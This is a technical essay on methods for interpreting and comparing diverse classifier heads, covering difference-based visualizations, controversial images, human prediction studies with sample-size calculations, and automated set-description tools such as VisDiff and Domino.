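Finding the images that maximize and minimize each head's score separately can hide the difference between the heads. For example, suppose $x_1$ measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird and $x_2$ how much the background looks like water, both from 0 to 1, and that head A's score is $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ while head B's is $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both heads give their highest score, 1, to a waterbird on water and their lowest, 0, to a landbird on land. Their highest- and lowest-scoring images are therefore the same, although a waterbird on land scores 0.9 with head A and 0.1 with head B.

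*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result of this kind. For neural networks in general, a person who has the exact inputs that maximize and minimize a function, along with both values, still cannot be sure of predicting correctly whether a new input's score will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds even if the person knows that the function is a weighted sum plus a constant, as long as the input has more than one dimension.

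Subtracting the heads' scores helps with this problem. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that the shared body produces for image $x$. If both heads are linear, then

$$s_A(x) = w_A \cdot \phi(x) + b_A, \qquad s_B(x) = w_B \cdot \phi(x) + b_B,$$

$$s_A(x) - s_B(x) = (w_A - w_B)\cdot\phi(x) + (b_A - b_B).$$

The last bracket is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which image gives the largest difference. The user can therefore treat $w_A - w_B$ as the weights of a new head and visualize that head. In the invented example, the difference is $0.8(x_1 - x_2)$, which is largest for a waterbird on land and smallest for a landbird on water, the two kinds of image that distinguish the concepts.

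The derivation assumes that both heads use the same $\phi$, which is true for DivDis but not for D-BAT's separate networks. Maximizing $s_A - s_B$ is still possible with two networks, but there is no single direction to inspect. Rescaling the heads so that $w_A$ and $w_B$ have the same length, and dividing each bias by the same factor as its head's weights, also helps because otherwise the head with larger weights will dominate the difference.

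The same subtraction works for Grad-CAM. Subtracting the two heads' maps before setting negative values to zero shows where in a real image the difference in scores comes from. The average of this difference map over all positions is exactly $(w_A - w_B)\cdot\phi(x)$.

A large difference in scores doesn't always mean that the heads disagree. If a positive score means "waterbird", scores of 9 and 2 differ by 7 but give the same label. Let $d$ be the difference and $m$ the average of the two scores, so that $s_A = m + d/2$ and $s_B = m - d/2$. Head A says "waterbird" and head B says "landbird" exactly when $d/2 > |m|$. A better quantity to maximize is therefore

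$$\frac{d}{2} - |m| = \min(s_A, -s_B).$$

Generating images for both directions of disagreement can help show whether a head is reacting to novelty. For a bird head and a background head, ideal images would show a waterbird on land in one direction and a landbird on water in the other. The novelty head from the earlier example reverses its answer on bright images, so ideal images for it and the bird head would show a bright waterbird in one direction and a bright landbird in the other. If both images share a feature absent from the source data, one of the heads may be reacting to novelty.

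### Images that make two classifiers disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used nearly the same objective to compare image classifiers with people. They look for an image that classifier A confidently assigns to class $y_a$ and classifier B to class $y_b$, by maximizing

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(y_a \mid x),\ p_B(y_b \mid x)\,\}.$$

The minimum is high only if both probabilities are high. Golan and colleagues used classifiers that could detect several classes in one image, so they also included $1 - p_A(y_b \mid x)$ and $1 - p_B(y_a \mid x)$ in the minimum. With only two labels and probabilities that come from a logistic function of the scores, maximizing $c$ is the same as maximizing $d/2 - |m|$. The program starts from noise and follows the gradient until the image stops improving. Golan and colleagues kept images with $c$ of at least 0.75.

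The first experiment compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits with ratings from 30 people. They looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. The second experiment compared seven classifiers of small photographs with ratings from 60 people.

When both classifiers were trained only to tell the classes apart, the images generally meant nothing to people. One classifier would confidently detect a 3 and the other a 7 in what looked like noise. Training a classifier on additional images without digits did not prevent this. When one classifier was a generative model, which also learns what images of each digit look like, people could almost always recognize the digit that the generative model had detected. A generative model predicted people's ratings best for digits, and a hybrid of the two types did best for photographs.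 But no classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

Diverse heads are usually ordinary classifiers, so the images they produce may well be meaningless, but the heads could still follow concepts on real images. The classifiers that had classified noise as digits predicted people's ratings of ordinary test digits better than the best generative model did.

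A controversial image, one on which classifiers confidently disagree, is not evidence of a second concept. Golan and colleagues used optimization to find such images for nine digit classifiers that had all learned the same labels. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six networks on randomly chosen faces and on faces optimized to separate the networks. The early layers of different networks represented similarities between the random faces in much the same way, but on the optimized faces, each layer differed clearly from every layer of the other networks. Optimization can therefore magnify differences that hardly matter on ordinary images.

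The number of images also grows quickly with the number of heads, since 20 heads form 190 pairs. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) compares many models with fewer images by finding the two distortions of an image for which the models' sensitivities vary most. If each round of comparison with human sensitivity eliminates half of the models, $N$ models require about $2\log_2 N$ distortions in total, or about nine for 20 heads. This is useful for finding the most human-like head, but it would leave most of the other heads unexplained.

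### How much people learn from generated images

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a feature visualization can be completely unrelated to what a network does with real images. They gave an image classifier a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural image or a visualization in progress. An output unit still responded to feathers in natural images, but its visualization could show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Changing every visualization in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another network almost identical without changing its accuracy.

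Geirhos and colleagues also ran a check on an unmodified network, which is more relevant to diverse heads because these are unlikely to have been sabotaged. They compared how strongly the units in each layer responded to natural images of a class and to the visualization for that class. If the visualization explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the responses to the visualization were about as similar to the responses to cat photographs as the responses to photographs of other things were. The similarity increased only in the last third. They point out that passing this check would not prove that a visualization is reliable, but failing it is a bad sign. They recommend using visualizations for exploration, not confirmation. For diverse heads, this means using a visualization to think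 of an attribute and then testing it by editing that attribute in new images.

Experiments with people also give generated pictures only modest support. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed 323 crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and asked which would activate a unit inside a network more. The workers were right 67% of the time with nine feature visualizations of the unit for reference, and 60% with no reference images. Replacing some or all of the visualizations with natural images gave about the same accuracy. Later work, including a study with 191 participants described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), has used similar tasks to compare visualization methods.

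A larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), reached a more negative conclusion from over 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. Participants saw two natural images and guessed which one activated the unit more strongly. They were right about 80% of the time with natural reference images, and did worse with generated ones for every network. The two images in this test were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images for an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy with generated references fell close to chance (50%). These were units inside the network, so the figures may not apply exactly to output heads, but a head combines many such units and could easily be harder to interpret.

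Visualization methods have improved since then. *VITAL* (2025) guides the generated image toward the statistics of real images, and it did better than earlier methods in almost every part of a study with 58 people. More natural images are easier to understand, but part of the improvement may come from the real images rather than the network.

### Controls for generated images

Images generated to show what a head responds to often look like noise without an image prior, a constraint that makes them look natural. Some methods shift and rotate the image slightly at each step, while others search only among the outputs of a generator trained on real images. *DiG-IN* (2023), for example, uses a diffusion model to generate images that bring out differences between classifiers. Image priors can make a head appear to follow a concept when it doesn't, because a generator that can only produce birds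 in landscapes will produce a bird in a landscape for any head.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) shows how misleading such visualizations can be. It used a generator to make 1,008 controversial images targeting four networks trained to resist small changes to the input. Every image made two networks disagree as intended and contained something that looked like an object. The 60 participants largely agreed with one another about what they saw, but they agreed with the networks no more often than chance. The participants evidently saw real structure in the images that the networks weren't using.

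To find out how much of a picture comes from the prior, the user can repeat the procedure with a random vector of the same length as $w_A - w_B$, keeping the generator, number of steps and starting images the same. Suppose the generator produces each of the four combinations of bird and background equally often, and the random vectors are not biased toward any of them. About 25% of the vectors will then give a waterbird on land. If, hypothetically, 18 of 20 pairs of trained heads gave a waterbird on land, the prior alone would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison needs many random vectors because all the images from a single one may happen to look alike.

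Random vectors are also a weak baseline, since they don't fit the source labels. Heads trained for the noise floor, where no second concept is available, are a stricter one. If the body was pretrained on ImageNet, visualizations of even these heads may show recognizable textures or animals, because the body already detects many of them.

Retraining the real heads with new seeds shows whether a picture is peculiar to one run. The user has to match the heads across runs before comparing pictures, because swapping heads 1 and 2 reverses the direction of the difference. If the body has also changed, its features may no longer correspond, so the weight vectors are not comparable, but the pictures and the differences in scores on the same real images still are. Generating several pictures for one pair of heads from different starting images gives a baseline for how much variation to expect.

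The results of removing the image prior are harder to interpret. If the waterbird on land turns into noise, the prior may have supplied the bird, or the heads may respond to birds in real images but also to noise, as the ordinary digit classifiers did. If a trace of the bird remains, that is fairly good evidence that the bird came from the heads. A second generator, trained on different images, is a useful intermediate step, because a feature that appears with both generators is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

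Feature visualizations usually activate a network much more strongly than natural images do, so they can show behaviour that never occurs on real inputs. To limit this, the user can calculate the score $d/2 - |m|$ for every target image and stop the optimization when the generated image's score reaches, say, the 99th percentile of the target scores. If the waterbird on land appears only at scores far beyond this range, it is weak evidence of why the heads disagree on the target data.

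## Showing people the inputs on which heads disagree

Real target images avoid the main problems of generated ones because no image prior shapes them and the heads' outputs on them are ordinary behaviour. A user can collect the images on which two heads disagree, show them to people, and ask what distinguishes the heads. This is easy to do, and people may think of concepts that nobody has annotated. But people can find something to say about almost any collection of pictures, so their suggestions need a separate test.

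### Sorting the disagreements

The ranking that Lee and colleagues use to choose images for labelling is also a good start for choosing images to look at. It sorts the target inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|.$$

However, a large distance between two heads' probabilities does not guarantee different labels. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.52 are further apart than 0.65 and 0.25, but only the second pair gives opposite labels. Ranking only the images with opposite labels is better. With many heads, ranking the images for one pair of heads at a time also helps. The total disagreement among 20 heads is largest when they split ten against ten, and each top image may split them differently.

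The user then divides the images by the direction of disagreement. On the Waterbirds validation images, a head A that classifies birds perfectly and a head B that classifies backgrounds perfectly disagree on 599 images. Only head A predicts "waterbird" for the 133 waterbirds on land, and only head B predicts it for the 466 landbirds on water. If the display mixed the two directions, it could consist almost entirely of landbirds on water. Showing 20 images from each direction side by side makes the contrast much easier to see.

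### The tank photographs

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman for Aligned AI, demonstrates such a display using an old story about camouflaged tanks. In Neil Fraser's 1998 version, the Pentagon photographed 100 scenes with tanks hidden behind trees and 100 with only trees. A neural network learned to sort the photographs correctly, but its answers on a new set were random. Eventually someone noticed that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones.

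Leask and colleagues call the story apocryphal, but they recreated it with the weather reversed. They fine-tuned a vision transformer (an image network) from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The classifier separated 30 training images perfectly. They then ran it on similar unlabelled images in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. When they sorted 30 randomly chosen images from this set by the classifier's certainty, the "tank" end contained more images without tanks than with them.

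Their algorithm then produced a second hypothesis about the labels and a classifier that followed it. To compare the two classifiers, they looked for the images that the original most strongly classified as tanks and the new one classified as forests, and the reverse. They write that "just looking at the two most extreme images is sufficient" to tell the hypotheses apart. They also report that the second classifier labelled the unlabelled images correctly.

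This example illustrates the display well but is weak evidence that it works on unknown cues. Leask and colleagues planted the brightness cue themselves, and anyone who has read the story knows to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from their experiments that explanations can reveal a visible cue if the user knows of it beforehand. The post gives no details of the algorithm, and a reader who asked for some was referred to a forthcoming paper. The post also reports no test of whether people who did not know the cue could identify it or predict either classifier's answers.

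Two images are also too few to single out one difference. Suppose a person can notice 40 yes-or-no attributes unrelated to the heads, each independent of the others and present in half of the images. Two images will differ on 20 of them on average. With three images from each direction, an average of 1.25 irrelevant attributes still separate the groups perfectly, and with five the average falls to 0.08. Even five images from each direction is optimistic, because real attributes are correlated and people accept patterns with exceptions.

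### Patterns in arbitrary groups

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people's descriptions of a group of images are right. It studied the errors of one object detector, not diverse heads, but the task was very similar. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of image on which the detector did badly. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had assembled 40 of the 60 groups, and the other 20 were random samples of the detector's errors. The students did not know which were which.

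Johnson and colleagues then collected images that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below its usual accuracy for that object. They could find enough matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the group | Images that fit the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
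| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

The students found descriptions that fitted almost half of the images in the random groups, even though these groups were designed to have no common theme. Among the algorithms' groups, descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct about as often as descriptions overall (60% compared with 61%). Three students described each group, and all three had the same idea for only 25% of the algorithms' groups.

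Johnson and colleagues suggest that fit fails to predict correctness because the algorithms select errors, so a group can contain all the detector's failures on a kind of image it usually handles well. Disagreement sets have the same flaw. Suppose two heads disagree on 30 of 300 pictures of birds in bamboo. The 20 top-ranked images could all show bamboo. Bamboo would then look like the reason for the disagreement, even though the heads agree on 90% of the bamboo pictures.

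Showing people only top-ranked images can be misleading, because people who do well on extreme images may do much worse on others, as happened with the units that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that checking a description against the most activating inputs measures only recall, the share of those inputs that the description fits. By that standard, "an outdoor scene" would be an excellent description of almost any group of Waterbirds images. Top-ranked images are still common in user studies. *FaCT* (2025), for example, showed participants the ten images that most activated each concept. A display for diverse heads should also include disagreements drawn at random.

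People can nevertheless identify real differences, especially if they get feedback. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 26 non-experts to compare images that a classifier got right with images it got wrong, and to complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." A program used CLIP to find the images that matched the phrase, and displayed a score for how well the phrase picked out the errors. Participants could then revise their phrase. Retraining with these phrases raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 17.1% on two datasets.

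Such a score would also help people who compare heads, since the heads' answers can replace the labels "right" and "wrong". But if someone tries many phrases and keeps the one that scores highest, that phrase may fit only the images in the display. It needs to be tested on other images, preferably by people who have not seen the display.

### A blind prediction test

One way to run this test is to divide the work between describers, who propose a concept for each head, and predictors, who see only what the describers wrote:

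1. Take target images that the heads did not train on, and divide them into a display set and a test set.
2. Show the describers disagreements from the display set, divided by direction, and ask them to write a rule for each head.
3. Give each predictor one rule and no example images. Ask for the head's answer on disagreements from the test set, with equal numbers from each direction.
4. Compare the predictions with the head's real answers, and repeat the procedure with control groups.

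The describers should write rules for answers, such as "X when the background is water", instead of themes such as "water". The letters X and Y replace "waterbird" and "landbird" because a predictor who sees the real labels may classify the bird instead of applying the rule. The sample should have equal numbers of each answer because a perfect bird head predicts "landbird" on 466 of the 599 disagreements above, so in an unbalanced sample a predictor who always gave that answer would be right 78% of the time.

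*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) used a similar test on groups of images that networks had formed without labels. Participants read a short description of a group, then chose which of two new images belonged to it. Others saw ten example images instead of a description. Participants could answer only one description task about each group per day, which kept them from learning the group from the test itself.

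Written descriptions often worked well. For the groups that corresponded least to ImageNet categories in a network from a method called SeLa, people chose correctly 84.2% of the time with a description and 71.8% with examples. Laina and colleagues note that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can convey more than a few pictures can. The choice of wrong image also made a large difference. For the SeLa groups that corresponded best to ImageNet categories, accuracy with examples fell from 98.8% to 72.2% when the wrong image came from the most similar other group instead of a random one. A vague rule can therefore pass if the test images are easy to tell apart.

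Predictors should also commit to an answer before they see the head's answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies of visual explanations with 50 people each. When participants saw a classifier's answer for a bird photograph along with a Grad-CAM map, they judged 72.4% of the right answers to be right, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw one map for each of four possible answers, without class names, and had to pick the classifier's answer. They succeeded 69.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The second task is more informative because participants can't do well by accepting every answer the classifier gives.

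*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable results. This is a fair objection to the ratings, but it doesn't apply to counts of correct predictions.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well people learn to predict a classifier from examples. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers on seven new ones. One classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, which was snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images in the study, so participants who went by the animal would score 50%. Some participants also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests. Accuracy in the last session was:

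| Shown while studying | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Answers and an uninformative map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Answers and SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Answers and Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, but people who saw 15 images with only the classifier's answers still correctly predicted its answers for fewer than two thirds of new images. This casts doubt on the claim that two images are enough, although images chosen for extreme disagreement should be more revealing than these were. Also showing describers a difference map could help, but it may do little for subtle concepts, since no map gave a significant improvement on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show people where to look but not what to look for.

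The results also need two controls. In the first, the user shuffles the same images between the two groups before showing them to describers. The resulting rules contain no information about the heads, but people using them may still predict a bird head better than chance, because anyone who sees bird pictures may guess that the heads classify birds. In the second, describers and predictors go through the whole procedure with heads trained for the noise floor, where no second concept is available. If people predict these heads just as well as the real ones, their success with the real heads is not evidence of a second concept.

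To check that the test can detect a bad rule, a user could also give some predictors a rule that is known to be right on only 70% of the images. If they score as well as predictors with a perfect rule, they are probably not paying attention to the rules. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a prediction study that varied explanation quality in a similar way. Participants learned to predict a simulated AI's answers from heatmaps that overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and then made predictions without heatmaps.

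Language models could replace the predictors at much lower cost, but they may solve the task without using the rule. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this problem with text classifiers. In one condition, the prompt tells the language model to reproduce the classifier's output even if the language model would disagree with it. Other prompts hide the class names. *DUNE* (2026) uses a fully automatic test in which one model helps choose a concept for a unit and a different model judges whether the concept is present in held-out images.

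### How many judgements are needed

Suppose a useful rule lets predictors get 70% of a head's answers right, compared with 50% for guessing. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the usual approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.7 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 46.6,$$

or 47 independent judgements. At least 31 of the 47 must be right for the result to be significant. (An exact calculation puts the power at about 78%, and 49 judgements bring it just above 80%.) A weaker rule needs a much larger study, with 194 judgements to tell 60% from 50%.

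The calculation treats 50% as known. If the comparison is instead with predictors given rules from shuffled groups, and they get about 50% right, both rates are uncertain and the test needs 93 judgements in each condition.

A score of 70% can also understate the rule's accuracy. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time when they judged whether an image contained something clear, such as a lizard. Predictors with the same error rate would score 87% with a perfect rule, and a score of 70% would mean the rule is right on about 77% of the images. Taking the majority answer of three people reduces the error to about 5% if their mistakes are independent.

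Judgements are often not independent, because some people are more careful than others and some images are harder. If each person judges $m$ images and each image receives $k$ judgements, the required number grows by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\rho_p + (k-1)\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_p$ is the correlation between judgements by the same person and $\rho_i$ the correlation between judgements of the same image. For an illustration, take $\rho_p = 0.1$ and $\rho_i = 0.3$. Seven people who each judge 20 different images make 140 judgements, which are worth about 48 independent ones. If all seven judge the same 20 images, the 140 judgements are worth only about 30. It would then take 21 people and 420 judgements to reach the equivalent of 47.

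In the study by Laina and colleagues, three people answered each task, and the reported agreement implies a correlation of about 0.17 between answers to the same task. The 600 answers therefore carried about as much information as 450 independent ones, a small loss because each task had only three answers. The confidence interval for the 71.8% result, however, matches what 600 independent answers would give. Zimmermann and colleagues had 30 people judge each unit, but never showed the same person a unit twice within a task, so participants could not learn about a unit as they went along.

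Testing more rules raises the chance that a useless one appears to work. If ten describers write ten useless rules and the user tests each one separately, there is about a 22% chance that at least one scores significantly above 50%. The best rule therefore needs a second test on fresh images, as does the best attribute from a search through many. A significant result for one pair of heads is also weak evidence of what the training method usually produces, however many people take part. Finding that out requires testing new heads from several training runs.

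### Describing the set or describing a head

A concept can describe the disagreement set perfectly even if neither head follows it. In the earlier example of 1,000 target images, head A follows the bird, head B follows the background, and head C follows the bird but reverses its answer on bright images, so A and C disagree on exactly the bright images.

| Pair | All disagreements | Head A alone says "waterbird" | The other head alone says "waterbird" |
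|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Birds on mismatched backgrounds | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
| A and C | Bright images | Bright waterbirds | Bright landbirds |

Heads A and B disagree exactly when the bird doesn't match the background, but neither head classifies images by whether they match. Similarly, brightness explains where heads A and C disagree, but head C does not classify images by brightness. A describer who compares the two directions of disagreement between heads A and C will miss brightness, because the images in both groups are bright. To find it, the describer has to compare the images on which the heads disagree with those on which they agree.

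A false rule can also pass a test that uses only disagreements. On the bright images, head C labels every landbird "waterbird" and every waterbird "landbird". A describer may therefore write that head C gives the opposite of the bird's label. Predictors with this rule will be right on every disagreement but wrong on all 500 images where the heads agree. Heads A and B have a similar problem. The rule "waterbird when the background is land" predicts head A's answers on all of their disagreements, but it is wrong for waterbirds on water, which both heads label "waterbird", and for all the source images.

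Predictors therefore need test images of both kinds, and the user should report their accuracy on each kind separately. To test a claim about the disagreement set, the user should separately ask predictors whether the heads disagree on an image, not what either head outputs.

If disagreements are rare, a random sample will be mostly agreements. Oikarinen and colleagues had a similar problem with rare concepts. They sampled the most informative images more often and weighted each one by the probability of choosing it in a uniform sample divided by the probability they used. This took roughly 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach about the same accuracy. If two heads disagree on 10% of the target images, a user can draw half of the test images from the disagreements, then weight those by 0.2 and the rest by 1.8. With these weights, a rule that is right on 90% of the disagreements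 and 60% of the agreements has an estimated accuracy of 63% on the target data.

Another test uses edited images. The predictor sees an image, the head's answer and the rule, and then predicts the head's answer to the same image with a different background. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation, as opposed to forward simulation, where people predict the answer to an input directly. Counterfactual simulation would quickly separate the two rules for head A, since only the false one implies that a new background will change the answer.

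A careful describer who sees both kinds of comparison might work out the full rule for head C, "follow the bird, but give the opposite answer if the image is bright". Predictors would then do well on every kind of image, because the rule is true of the head. Recognizing head C as a novelty head still requires the earlier check of brightness against the source labels.

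## Finding candidate concepts when none are annotated

Daniels and colleagues start from a fixed list of human concepts, so the only unknown is which head follows which concept. Outside a benchmark, the list is usually unknown too. A user can still measure the noise floor and repeat the training, but this only shows whether there is a stable disagreement to explain. Scoring a head against annotations and editing both require a specific attribute. Visualization and inspection can suggest an attribute but can't confirm it, because people also find patterns in meaningless pictures and random groups of images.

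The user therefore needs candidate concepts. Once someone proposes a concept such as "brightness", annotators can record it and software can change it, which makes the stricter tests possible. Candidates can be generated with little effort using language models, and a program can check each one on far more images than a person would look at.

### Describing two sets of images automatically

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, introduced VisDiff, a method that takes two sets of images and writes descriptions that are true more often of set 1 than of set 2. To compare two heads, a user could put the images that only head A calls "waterbird" in set 1 and those that only head B calls "waterbird" in set 2. VisDiff has three steps:

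1. BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, describes 20 random images from each set.
2. GPT-4, a language model, reads the captions and proposes ten descriptions that should fit set 1 better. Two more rounds with new random images bring the total to 30.
3. CLIP measures how well each description matches every image in both sets.

The score for a description, called the AUROC, is the probability that a random image from set 1 matches it better than a random image from set 2. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For an attribute that is simply present or absent, with ties counted as half, the score is

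$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two sets that have the attribute. If 60% of set 1 and 20% of set 2 have it, the score is 0.7.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of sets with known differences. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote two contrasting phrases and the researchers downloaded 100 images for each phrase. An easy pair contrasts dogs and cats playing in a park, and a hard one contrasts sushi topped with salmon and with tuna. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary photographs with images in a particular style or setting, such as sketches or night scenes. GPT-4 judged whether each description matched the known difference and gave half a point for a partial match:

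| Pairs | Score of the top description | Best score in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | 88% | 99% |
| Medium (50) | 75% | 86% |
| Hard (50) | 61% | 80% |
| Style or setting (37) | 78% | 96% |

Over all 187 pairs, the top description scored about 75%. People who looked at the same sets wrote down the intended difference 76% of the time, though they could list up to five differences and decided for themselves whether one matched. The CLIP step clearly helps, since the top description scored only 54% on the hard pairs without it.

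These sets are cleaner than most disagreement sets would be. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the sets of each hard pair, the top description's score fell from 63% to 49%. This drop is fairly small, since even a perfect description of the original difference could then score an AUROC of only 0.7.

The application closest to diverse heads compared CLIP, used as a classifier, with a ResNet-50. Set 1 contained the images that only CLIP classified correctly, and set 2 contained the rest. The top descriptions included close-ups of everyday objects, product labels, and people interacting with objects. Dunlap and colleagues note that the first two fit earlier findings about CLIP, but they didn't edit any images to check.

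The researchers did check a similar VisDiff description, which said that ResNets do worse on images of people interacting with objects. They used an object detector to find images with people, and ResNet-50 was 67.2% accurate on those and 70.0% accurate on the rest. The description was one of the two highest-scoring and the difference was real, but a gap of less than 3 points can explain only a small part of the errors. A user with diverse heads should therefore report each description's AUROC along with how often the heads disagree when the description applies and when it doesn't.

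### Scoring the proposals on new images

VisDiff scores its proposals on the full sets, including the images that were described to GPT-4. When each set has 100 images, three random samples of 20 cover about 49 different images on average, so nearly half of the images used for scoring were also used to generate the proposals. VisDiff also discards descriptions that fail a statistical test at the 5% level, but Dunlap and colleagues mention no correction for testing 30 descriptions.

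To avoid both problems, the user can split the disagreement images in half before captioning, use one half to generate proposals and the other to score them, and test each of the 30 proposals at a significance level of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. For perfect bird and background heads on the Waterbirds validation images, this leaves 66 waterbirds on land and 233 landbirds on water for scoring. By the usual approximation, a proposal then needs an AUROC of about 0.62 to pass, compared with 0.57 without the correction. The higher threshold matters little, because a concept that really explains the disagreement should score much higher. Proposals from discarded prompts or rounds also count toward the total that divides 0.05.

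Dunlap and colleagues did use new images when they compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used VisDiff to propose differences between images generated from one set of prompts, then scored those differences again on images generated from another set. "Vibrant colors" scored 0.72 on the original images and 0.70 on the new ones. Another proposed difference was that the newer version drew more frames and borders. An edge detector found long, straight white lines in 13.6% of the newer version's images and 5.4% of the older version's. This is especially good evidence because an edge detector is unlikely to make the same mistakes as CLIP.

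If set 1 contains only waterbirds on land and set 2 only landbirds on water, "a seabird" and "a forest" both separate the sets perfectly, so the scores can't be used to tell which head relies on the bird. To find that out, it is better to compare the images that one head calls "waterbird" (set 1) with those it calls "landbird" (set 2), and to do this separately for each head. On the full Waterbirds validation set, "water in the background" would ideally score 1 for the background head and 0.5 for the bird head.

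At a low mix rate, aligned images inflate this score just as they inflate accuracy. With balanced classes, sampling equal numbers of images on which the heads agree and disagree brings the wrong concept's score back to 0.5. Finding what triggers a novelty head still requires comparing all the disagreements with all the agreements.

A description that passes still shows only a correlation. The user then has to edit the attribute in new images, with a placebo edit as a control, and check whether the attribute predicts the source labels.

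### Newer versions of the method

*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) adapted VisDiff to images of pedestrians, vehicles and road signs, using newer, freely downloadable models that can process many images at once. Proposals generated directly from images were about as accurate as those generated from captions, so the caption step may no longer be needed. The top description scored 73% on pairs of sets downloaded from the web and 56% on pairs from annotated driving data, where some differences, such as that between a parked car and a stopped car with a driver inside, were difficult even for people.

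They also tested rare differences by adding unrelated images to both sets. Accuracy stayed about the same until these made up half of the images, then dropped quickly. This could be a serious problem for diverse heads that disagree for several reasons. A cue present in 1% of set 1 has a 45% chance of appearing at least once in the 60 images sampled for proposals. Truetsch and colleagues give the example of ambulances, which make up only 42 of 784,444 annotated vehicles in one driving dataset.

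A demonstration without a known answer compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. Annotations or outside sources, such as temperature records for "people wearing t-shirts", supported all of the top eight descriptions. Some of these descriptions had an AUROC of only about 0.54, so a low score can reflect a real but uncommon difference. Five of the eight concerned construction work, so they are closer to one finding than five.

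For the proposal step, *ImageSet2Text* (2025) summarizes each set as a graph and gives the language model these graphs instead of individual captions. This improved the results in five of six comparisons.

### Clustering the disagreements

A single description may not fit all the images two heads disagree on if the disagreements have several causes. For example, the heads might disagree on some images because of the background and on others because of a watermark. Grouping similar images and then describing each group could separate the causes.

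Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method of this kind for a classifier's errors. Johnson and colleagues later used its groups in their study of how people describe images. Domino uses CLIP or a similar model to turn each image into a list of numbers $z$, then looks for groups of images that have similar $z$, the same true label and the same predicted label. To find groups of disagreements instead, a user could replace the two labels with the answers $a$ and $b$ of two heads. The method would then choose the groups to maximize the total, over all images, of

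$$\log \sum_{j} P(j)\,P(z \mid j)\,P(a \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(b \mid j)^{\gamma},$$

where $j$ runs over the groups. A large $\gamma$ favours groups in which the heads give the same pair of answers throughout, while a small one favours groups of similar-looking images.

To name a group of errors, Domino averages the group's $z$ values, subtracts the average for the most common class in the group, and finds the closest match among thousands of phrases. The subtraction prevents it from describing every group of bird pictures as "bird". For disagreements, it would probably be more useful to subtract the average for the images on which the heads agree.

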